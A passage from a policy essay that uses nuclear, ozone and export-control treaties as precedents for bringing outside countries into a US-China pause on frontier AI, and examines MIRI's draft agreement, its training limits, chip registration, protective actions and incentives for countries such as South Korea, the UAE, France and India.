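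The US and China could also begin a pause without the others. An outside country would probably need at least a year to catch up, so the two could make other countries' participation a condition for continuing past, say, the first nine months. Other governments would then have a deadline, and the US and China would lose little if it passed and they resumed development. However, if the US and China thought the pause was worth keeping anyway, other countries might guess that they wouldn't resume. Scher and colleagues also prefer to start small, with transparency measures before a full agreement, partly because arms control has usually developed in stages.

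There is little direct evidence of how other countries would respond to an agreement they had no part in. Some factors would favour joining, such as the lack of other chip suppliers for countries that stayed out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that if the US and China closed their markets to AI systems that didn't meet agreed standards, other states would have a strong incentive to sign.

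Other effects would make joining less likely. Two leaders that have paused are easier to overtake, so G rises. Joining would bring less prestige if it meant accepting rules that others had written. An excluded government could also come to think the danger is smaller, because a warning is less convincing when it comes from the two countries whose lead the pause would protect. The US and China could reduce that suspicion by sharing the test results that persuaded them to stop.

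## What happened when capable countries stayed out of earlier treaties?

Capable countries that stayed out of earlier agreements mostly carried on until they had what they wanted. France and China refused to join the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and France continued such tests until 1974 and China until 1980. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes, largely because they depended on the US for their defence and it pressed them hard to stop. Four cases can't establish a rule, and none of them involved a technology quite like AI, but they are evidence of how governments actually behaved, which a model of treaty-making can't provide.

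### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China was about a year away from testing one.

President Charles de Gaulle said the treaty would neither slow the arms race nor remove the danger of nuclear war. He said it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us" (TIME's *Cold War*). He also thought many countries had signed only because they couldn't have tested a bomb anyway, and he compared asking them not to test to asking someone not to swim across the Channel (TIME's *France*). He had a point, since few of the treaty's roughly 110 parties in 1980 could have built a bomb.

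China objected to the treaty's purpose. On 16 October 1964, the day of China's first nuclear test, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly held by the three nuclear powers". It also complained, fairly, that the US had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing. China had proposed in July 1963 that every country destroy all its nuclear weapons, which was an easy offer to make because it had none at the time.

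Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, lists known tests by year. Adding up his figures gives these totals:

| Country | Atmospheric and underwater tests to 1963 | The same from 1964 | Underground tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 217 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 494 |
| UK | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three original signatories carried out almost 1,200 underground tests after 1963, so the treaty changed where they tested but did little to stop them improving their weapons. China and France, which stayed out, also developed the weapons they wanted. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and France tested one in 1968.

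Before the signing, the US had tried to persuade France to join. In July 1963 Kennedy asked de Gaulle not to decide too early and offered to explore alternatives that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary (*Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*). About a week later, Kennedy hinted in public at nuclear help if France cooperated in NATO's nuclear defence, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*. De Gaulle wanted a nuclear force that didn't depend on the Americans, so American help gave him little reason to sign.

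The US considered using force to stop China from developing nuclear weapons. In April 1963 its most senior military officers studied how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban, with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants (Burr and Richelson 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). Officials also discussed a commando raid from Taiwan. They repeatedly asked the Soviet Union to join in action against China, but Soviet leaders refused, even though they had fallen out with Beijing. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, undercut the case for an attack by arguing that a Chinese bomb would barely change the balance of power in East Asia, while attacking without Soviet support would do the US serious political damage (Burr and Richelson 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). By September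 1964 the president's advisers opposed an unprovoked American strike, and China tested a bomb a month later.

France ended its atmospheric nuclear tests in 1974, after years of protests by Pacific governments, a Greenpeace campaign, and a ruling against it by the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction it denied. China continued until October 1980. When the US complained about China's last test, a Chinese official replied that China needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground, and could stop sooner if the US helped. This was partly an excuse, since by Fedchenko's count China had already carried out four underground tests. But according to the National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the US had approved similar help for France in 1975 to keep it from resuming atmospheric tests. France and China both signed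 a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, after a last round of underground tests, but that treaty has never come into force.

The US didn't consistently oppose the French tests either. From 1969 the Nixon administration avoided criticising them because it wanted better relations with Paris. The Pentagon secretly used French explosions to gather data it could no longer get from its own, and in 1973 it planned to send a radar signal between helicopters through a mushroom cloud. State Department officials warned that this came close to taking part in the tests. During an AI pause, Washington or Beijing might for similar reasons tolerate a laboratory in a friendly country that hadn't joined, and study its models.

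The most encouraging result for an AI pause is that the test ban survived. Neither the US nor the Soviet Union went back to atmospheric tests, even though two other countries were openly catching up. But the superpowers could be patient because they were still improving their own weapons through underground tests. Paused AI leaders would have no similar way to keep improving unless the agreement allowed one, and their lead would shrink every month.

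The harm from fallout also grows with each test, so the treaty achieved most of its benefit without France and China. Their 69 later tests were about 15% of the 457 that the three signatories had carried out by 1963. With AI, one careless outsider could be enough to cause the harm a pause is meant to prevent, and it would be harder to detect. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris thousands of kilometres from a test site, but a training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. And if an outsider needs only one to four years to catch up with the paused leaders, waiting 11 or 17 years for it to stop, as France and China eventually did, would take too long.

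### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promised never to build nuclear weapons and to accept the IAEA's inspections. Almost every country joined. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), four countries stayed out or left and built nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

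India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory because it let China keep its bomb but would have forbidden India to build one. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. Pakistan wanted a bomb because India had one, and its programme relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a company in the Netherlands. Both countries carried out tests in May 1998. The US imposed sanctions but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade, even though India still hadn't joined the treaty. The penalties were temporary for countries that others needed, and Indian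 officials would probably remember this if someone threatened them over AI.

Israel's policy is not to comment on its nuclear arsenal, and around 1970 the US, its main supporter, stopped pressing it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. By September 2017 it had carried out six tests. Sanctions made the country poorer but did not change its nuclear policy.

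Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 and South Korea in 1975, but both worked towards a nuclear bomb anyway. Both later stopped, mostly for reasons other than the treaty.

President Park Chung Hee of South Korea became interested in nuclear weapons when the Nixon administration planned to withdraw American troops, according to Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020). In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most of South Korea's senior defence planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually, and noted their growing doubts about American commitments (National Security Archive, *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part I*, 2017). Park authorised a weapons programme later that year. In June 1975 he told The Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

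South Korea was negotiating with France to buy a plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and with Canada about a reactor. American intelligence thought South Korea could have nuclear weapons by 1980, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). The US pressed President Park Chung Hee directly and persuaded both suppliers to cooperate, according to the Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, which draws on a CIA report, says some of the work continued. President Chun Doo Hwan's government closed the institutes involved in 1982.

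Taiwan took longer to give up its nuclear weapons work. In 1974 the CIA expected Taiwan to be able to make a nuclear device in about five years (Taipei Times 1999). Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not extract plutonium from used fuel, but the US had to confront his government again in 1977 and 1978. An American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chiang complained that the US was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He gave way because Taiwan would still need American weapons and security guarantees after Washington recognised Beijing. The work later resumed, and ended only after Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected in January 1988. Experts cited in Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing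 nuclear weapons* think Taiwan had come close to a bomb.

In both cases the US could offer its protection as a substitute for the bomb, since an ally that trusted that protection had less need of its own deterrent. It could also threaten to withdraw the protection, but this could backfire, because doubts about American protection had started the Korean programme. If the US used its alliances to enforce an AI pause while allies already doubted its promises, it might give them another reason to want powerful AI of their own.

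South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Gulf states still depend heavily on the US for their security, so the US could press them again. France and India depend on it much less. A security guarantee would also replace only part of what frontier AI offers. It could reassure South Korea about North Korea, but it could not make up for the income that Korean companies hoped to earn from AI. Memory chips and TSMC's factories also give South Korea and Taiwan leverage over the US that they did not have in the 1970s.

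*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the IAEA as one of the clearest precedents for controlling advanced AI. The comparison works fairly well for chips because inspectors can count them, as they count fuel rods. But an undeclared stock of separated plutonium is suspicious because plutonium has few civilian uses, while a hospital and a secret AI laboratory could own identical chips. Khan's stolen designs were also of little use until Pakistan had spent years building thousands of centrifuges, whereas someone who steals a trained AI model can run it within days on rented servers.

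*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that critics of the analogy also point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the prominent role of private companies in AI. The first criticism seems more serious. Governments know how to regulate companies, but nobody could make North Korea comply once it had decided not to. Other countries have lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea since 2006 because a country can have a bomb without detonating it, but they might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence.

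### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1989. Of the four cases, this one was the most successful at bringing in reluctant countries, using a trade ban, a delay and money.

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the agreement within a year of its taking effect. Later, members had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and restrict imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A company in a country that stayed out could therefore lose both its suppliers and its foreign customers.

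A country that hadn't ratified could still trade if it supplied data showing that it complied fully, according to an official note from the Global Atmosphere Division. This exception helped Taiwan, which couldn't join because most countries don't recognise it as a state, but cut its use of the chemicals anyway. An AI agreement could include Taiwan in the same way.

Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year. This limit was so generous that China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have qualified while using around 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly 30% of what the world used in 1986.

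China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both expected demand for refrigerators to grow quickly, and neither wanted to pay Western companies for the replacement chemicals. They asked for money and technology before they would join. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

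It is hard to say how much the fund mattered compared with the trade ban. The ban was in the 1987 text and hadn't persuaded China or India by itself, which suggests that the fund was decisive. But the ban also put more of their trade at risk as other countries joined and the market outside the treaty shrank. The two probably worked together, because the fund made joining affordable while that pressure was growing.

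AI chips resemble CFCs in that only a few companies make them, but the differences are larger. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so a country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators. A country that gives up frontier AI can use older models, but those won't help it overtake the leaders if that was its aim. An AI agreement also couldn't copy the ten-year delay, because ten years of unrestricted training could produce the system the pause was meant to prevent, whereas a latecomer's extra CFCs only thinned the ozone layer a little more.

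The fund would also look very small, since $240 million would buy fewer than 7,000 AI chips at about $35,000 each. Compensating a country that wanted AI mainly for its schools and hospitals might not cost much more than that. Paying a government to give up a serious frontier programme would cost far more, if it agreed at all.

Even this agreement needed constant monitoring. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then took action against illegal producers. The scientists found the emissions by measuring the air, which didn't require permission to enter a factory, but verifiers of an AI pause have no equivalent measurement.

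### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the Cold War's closest equivalent to today's restrictions on chipmaking equipment. From about 1950 it met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that its members would not sell to communist countries. It was not based on a treaty. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, and any member could block a decision. By 1987 it had 16 members, including Japan and most of NATO, according to the Reagan Library (1987).

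The US usually wanted longer lists of restricted goods than its allies did, partly because the allies earned more from trade with the East. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions that CoCom had placed on China, and most other members followed. The worst dispute came in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to deliver it anyway. Reagan withdrew the measure after five months. This precedent should worry supporters of the MATCH Act, which relies on much the same legal claim over foreign goods.

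Some capable countries stayed outside CoCom. Switzerland was officially neutral but made advanced machine tools, so a Soviet buyer might have gone there instead. Under American pressure, the Swiss quietly agreed in 1951 to limit their most sensitive exports. Countries that don't want to join an AI pause in public might accept a similar arrangement, though only the government that made a private promise can verify that it is being kept.

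CoCom's most famous failure involved companies from two member countries, Japan and Norway. In April 1981 a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB arranged to buy four computer-controlled milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which would make submarines quieter and harder to track. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*.

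CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model for civilian use. The company sold eight disguised machines in two secret shipments (TIME's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*). An investigation commissioned by Toshiba itself later found that people at the highest level of Toshiba Machine had approved the sales (The Christian Science Monitor). The ministry had relied on paperwork, and CoCom learned of the sale only when an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it in late 1985. Norway admitted violations in early 1987, and Japan did so by July, after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls "several months of foot-dragging".

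Toshiba wasn't the only supplier. Norwegian police found that British, French, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. This makes it hard to know how much the Toshiba machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter, especially since the submarines had begun to get quieter before those machines arrived.

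Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in July 1987, and both houses voted for trade sanctions. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions against the companies, and Reagan argued that the problem of diverted technology was broader than these two cases. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in March 1988. The fine was 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. Japan and Norway strengthened their laws, and Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the US for three years.

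An AI chip embargo would depend in the same way on the customs officers and courts of its least careful member. It would also have to stop much smaller goods. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for the 10,000 chips in the earlier catch-up example would weigh about 160 tonnes. Together they would weigh less than one of Toshiba's machines, and smugglers could split them into more than a thousand crates. Rewards for employees who report false paperwork would help. Fines would also have to be large enough to make the sale unprofitable, and Japan's fine was clearly too small for that.

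CoCom's members agreed on whom they were protecting themselves against. It closed in 1994, after the Cold War. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and has had trouble agreeing on which goods to control. A pause would bring the US and China into the same coalition, so their officials might have similar disagreements about every new chip. Even a perfect list of hardware would not cover trained models. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive and can cross a border without a customs inspection.

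## How could outside countries be brought in or contained?

The US and China could probably bring most outside countries into a pause by making membership the only reliable way to get AI chips. That would work less well on a country that makes its own chips, and threats of force would have little effect on one with nuclear weapons. Such countries would want a say in the rules, but the most detailed plan for a pause gives only the US and China a say.

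The plan is the fifteen-article draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI released in November 2025. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise. They also accept that governments aren't ready for it, and Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that his government still isn't.

### What a member would have to accept

The draft caps the total number of operations in a training run. The times in the table are for 1,000 H100s running at the speed used in the catch-up calculation.

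| Type of training | Rule | Time needed on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 hours |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval beforehand | 7 hours to 29 days |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 29 days |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 2.9 days |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit, and people could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave room for improvements in training methods. They would allow exemptions for specialised work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

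The approval rule could cause more arguments than the ban. Before a medium-sized run, the developer's government would have to give inspectors access to all the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. If a Korean company wanted to train a customer-service model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the Chinese inspector could stop it.

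Members would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers and move them into monitored buildings. They would then update the list every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so smaller clusters are of little use for a banned run. But Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. At that size, the rule would depend heavily on honest owners and informers.

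Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would set policy by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use and test models. In an emergency, its director could tighten the training limits for 30 days, but the Council would have to agree to keep them tighter for longer.

The other members would have no vote, but they could request inspections, make complaints and suggest amendments, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions. An amendment would take effect as soon as the US and China agreed on it, so a country could sign one agreement and later be bound by a stricter one. Taiwan could take part through a separate arrangement, much as it already admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the US and the IAEA.

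### What membership would offer

The main incentive to join is that members could keep their chips and buy more. Regulators would normally approve sales of AI chips between members. Both the US and China would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, because a country could build factories as a member and then leave.

MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that richer members should give poorer ones technical help and share the costs. The founders would do most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs the most. Under the draft, the Council's members would also pay the regular budget, so a small country could join quite cheaply.

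Giving other countries access to computing clusters would also cost the founders little. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them would cost about $175 million a year. That could be a generous offer to a government that wants AI for its hospitals and universities. But it is less than 1% of the $20 billion in membership benefits assumed in the earlier example of a country deciding whether to join, so it would hardly sway a government with serious frontier ambitions.

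### What staying out would cost

Under the draft, regulators would normally refuse to let outside countries buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The draft goes further than today's export controls because it would also require authorisation for sales of other advanced chips to outsiders. It defines an advanced chip as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the main processor in almost every phone and laptop sold today. If officials applied the rule to finished products, they could disrupt a country's whole economy. That would be a powerful threat, but carrying it out would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI.

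By default, outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would watch for banned training. Members could also end this access if necessary. MIRI also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from outside states, so that companies there couldn't undercut members by ignoring the rules. Further penalties would include limits on raw materials, economic sanctions and visa bans.

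A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 will test how well some of these measures work. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, roughly 47 times the size at which MIRI would make members register a cluster. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

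The US has thus claimed a power that a pause would need, to control the remote use of chips in other countries. But 750 H100s could exceed the draft's 10^24 limit in under six weeks, so a pause with that limit would need a much lower threshold. The American rule also depends on data centres finding out who really owns their customers.

MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as a good example of how to deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology, although sanctions didn't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

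### Researchers, and countries that want to leave

Under Article VIII, members must not help anyone carry out banned research, whether by paying for it, hosting it, teaching it or publishing it. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires a programmer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each member would have to stop the part of the work in its own country. If only the company's country had joined, it would have to stop the company, but the programmer could look for another employer.

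MIRI wants the rule to apply abroad, so a researcher who left a member country to continue banned work would risk arrest. The small number of people involved makes this more feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the US and other countries did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Paying all 5,000 the $350,000 a year that junior researchers earn at the leading American companies would cost $1.75 billion a year, about 0.25% of what the biggest American companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

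The ban on teaching and publishing would be harder to defend. In the US it might violate the constitutional right to free speech, and the Supreme Court has never settled that question even for nuclear secrets. Students and academics would also need to know what the ban covers, although the technical body could change that.

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or permanently disable all its registered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Read literally, the terms would require South Korea to give up the machines in Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories if it withdrew. This might deter it from leaving, but it might also deter it from joining. It's also unclear who could make the US or China comply.

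Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or all new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also move important clusters to third countries, which would confiscate them if the owner's government withdrew from the agreement. Hosting clusters would give countries such as Singapore a useful role, although they might be tempted to use the chips themselves.

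### Protective actions and the objections to them

Article XII covers a country, inside or outside the agreement, that seems to be building superintelligence. Members should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail or there is no time for them, a member may disrupt the work with cyber operations, seize chips and, as a last resort, disable or destroy hardware with military force.

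The draft sets limits on these "protective actions". They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting country must publicly state its purpose and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government. The Executive Council reviews each action, but because it decides by consensus, either the US or China could block a finding against itself.

A member may need less evidence to justify an action than the language suggests. Under Article II, the coalition would assume that any unauthorised run over the limit was aimed at superintelligence. A university in a country that had never signed could exceed that limit within a month using 1,000 H100s. A member would still have to show that force was necessary, but the presumption would make it easier for an aggressive government to begin making its case.

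Using force would also be hard to reconcile with international law. A treaty doesn't create obligations for countries that haven't consented to it. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers who accept earlier action mostly limit it to attacks that are about to happen. Training a model isn't an attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. The council could authorise force against an AI programme, but any permanent member could veto this.

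Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may have to include pre-emptive action because the threat from superintelligence is large and could develop quickly. They note that states already do this, citing the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that a country can take such action, but not that the action is legal. Their better argument is that governments frightened enough to attack would do so with or without a treaty, so agreeing on limits beforehand is useful.

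Critics could also object that an attack might start a war or make the target more determined. Some historians think the 1981 bombing led Iraq to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. The draft says members won't treat one another's protective actions as provocations, but this promise wouldn't bind the country under attack. If that country had nuclear weapons, the threat of an air strike would probably not be credible. MIRI's *Summary* replies that the agreement is meant to prevent such conflicts through inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to withdraw.

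The promise between members could still be valuable. Suppose the US disabled a data centre in a country friendly to China. If the two had agreed in advance on the evidence required and the limits on action, China would be less likely to see it as an attack on its own influence. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with earlier alliances between former enemies.

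Outside governments might object to Washington and Beijing making the decisions, since American and Chinese companies created most of the danger. Scher and colleagues answer that the structure reflects who has the power, and that a small Council can act quickly. The Council could add members later, and there would be a conference of all members every three years. This is a reasonable case for starting with two countries, but a less convincing one for keeping that arrangement permanently. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, none of whom has a veto.

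### Other ways to bring countries in

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by every UN member and an agency like the IAEA to approve large training runs. This arrangement would be far more legitimate than a council of only the US and China, but it would take years to negotiate, and a single government could refuse to sign.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining an agency of this kind with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Countries would join to keep their access to advanced chips, and they would not tolerate an unsafe "compute haven", just as they dislike tax havens. But according to the paper, such a system would encourage smuggling, chipmaking outside the agreement and research into methods that need fewer chips, and large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent limits on their supply.

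*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes chips that stop working if their licence isn't renewed or if they exceed a set amount of computation. Unlike an embargo, this could disable chips after a country has acquired them. But today's chips don't have such locks, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure locks would take two to five years to develop, which is longer than an outside country might need to catch up.

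Guaranteed access to the best existing models might satisfy governments that mainly want to use AI. MIRI expects access to the founders' technology to be a major incentive. The main weakness is that the company or government running a model can cut a customer off. Members could instead keep a copy of the model in a monitored data centre on their own soil. But 1,000 H100s could complete the largest permitted amount of further training in three days, so the monitors would have to notice quickly if someone intended to exceed that limit.

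Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a broader deal in 2024 called "Chips for Peace". The US and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and use export controls against countries that tried to undercut them. During a pause, however, the benefits might grow slowly, and the members would have to agree on who pays. A share of future profits is also worth little to a government that doubts the arrangement will last.

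*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) shows how concessions could persuade a strong developer to join. In a simplified version of its model, an equal agreement is worth 1 and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. A country joins if

C > p(1 − d)W,

where C is what the agreement is worth to it, p its chance of winning outside, d the chance of catastrophe and W the value of winning. If p is 80%, d is 30% and W is 1.5, racing is worth 0.84, so even a strong favourite joins. If W is 2, racing is worth 1.12, and the others would have to make the agreement 12% more valuable to it. An outsider with a 10% chance would get only 0.14 from racing. But its chances would improve once the leaders stopped, and it wouldn't really get zero if it lost, because the others' restraint would still protect it. The model therefore probably makes weaker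 countries look too easy to persuade.

Offering other countries seats in decision-making would require the founders to give up power rather than money. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states sharing the benefits. A large council could be slow, though. If each member has an independent 10% chance of blocking an urgent decision, a council of two approves it 81% of the time and a council of eight only 43%. Giving new members a vote but no veto would avoid most of this problem. South Korea, for example, might accept having a vote on chip production but none on military action.

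Scher and colleagues also list security among the benefits that could attract members. The draft's first stage includes an American and Chinese promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the two countries could extend that promise to every member. But governments would remember that Ukraine received security assurances from Russia, the US and Britain when it gave up its nuclear weapons in 1994, and that Russia has invaded it twice since then.

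Countries could also start as observers. The draft has no formal observer status, but in an early stage other countries would voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have, on the same forms as the US and China. A hesitant government could learn how inspections work before accepting them. It could also use the time to buy chips, so observers should register any new chips and decide whether to join within, say, a year.

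### South Korea, the Emirates, France and India

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure would work on these countries, assuming that the US and China act together.

| Measure | South Korea | UAE | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell AI chips | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trade restrictions | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Access to models and a share of the benefits | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
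| Security guarantee | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| A seat in decision-making | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Threat of force | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Very weak |

Three of the four already belong to a common forum. In November 2026, South Korea, the Emirates, India and six other countries joined the US in signing the San Francisco Declaration, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to follow. The declaration doesn't limit training. China has criticised such exclusive groups, so it might want to enforce a pause through a new forum rather than join an American one.

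South Korea could respond to an embargo by withholding memory chips. But it would find it hard to defy both the US and China, its two largest customers, which together buy well over a third of its exports. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China shut many of the Korean company Lotte's shops and discouraged tourists from visiting Korea. South Korea kept the system, but it had American support, which it would lack if it defied a pause that both countries backed.

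Pressure alone could still be a mistake, because inspectors would need the cooperation of Korean memory makers for years. The draft would let the Council limit the number of AI chips made each year, which would reduce SK Hynix's sales. South Korea could reasonably ask for a vote on that limit, some compensation and a withdrawal clause that left its factories alone. A firm American guarantee to defend it against North Korea would also help, if Seoul believed it.

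The Emirates are the easiest of the four to influence. They don't make advanced chips, and the new American rule requires licences for advanced chips going there, except in transactions that involve only preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The country would have a good reason to join the pause, because it could keep earning money from the Abu Dhabi campus by running existing models for customers, even after American companies there stopped training.

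The campus would need unusually close monitoring. If it reaches its planned size of about 20 million H100-equivalents, someone who diverted 1% of them could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in three and a half hours. Monthly visits would be useless against a run that short, so the campus would need the draft's continuous monitoring, along with network limits that make large training runs difficult.

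France would be much harder to coerce. The US could withhold the chips for France's planned gigawatt campus, but the 3,000 chips that Mistral used to train Mistral Large 3 could complete a banned run in ten days. Tariffs would hit the whole EU, and a 2023 law lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion. France also has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, so threatening it with force would be absurd and dangerous.

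France is more likely to join an agreement it helped to write. The founders could offer it a seat on the Council from the first day, instead of the kind of help that failed to win over de Gaulle in 1963. They could perhaps also base the inspection agency or a joint safety laboratory in France. A precedent for the laboratory is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France whose members include the US, China, India and South Korea. ITER is many years late, so the pause shouldn't depend on the laboratory's results arriving on time.

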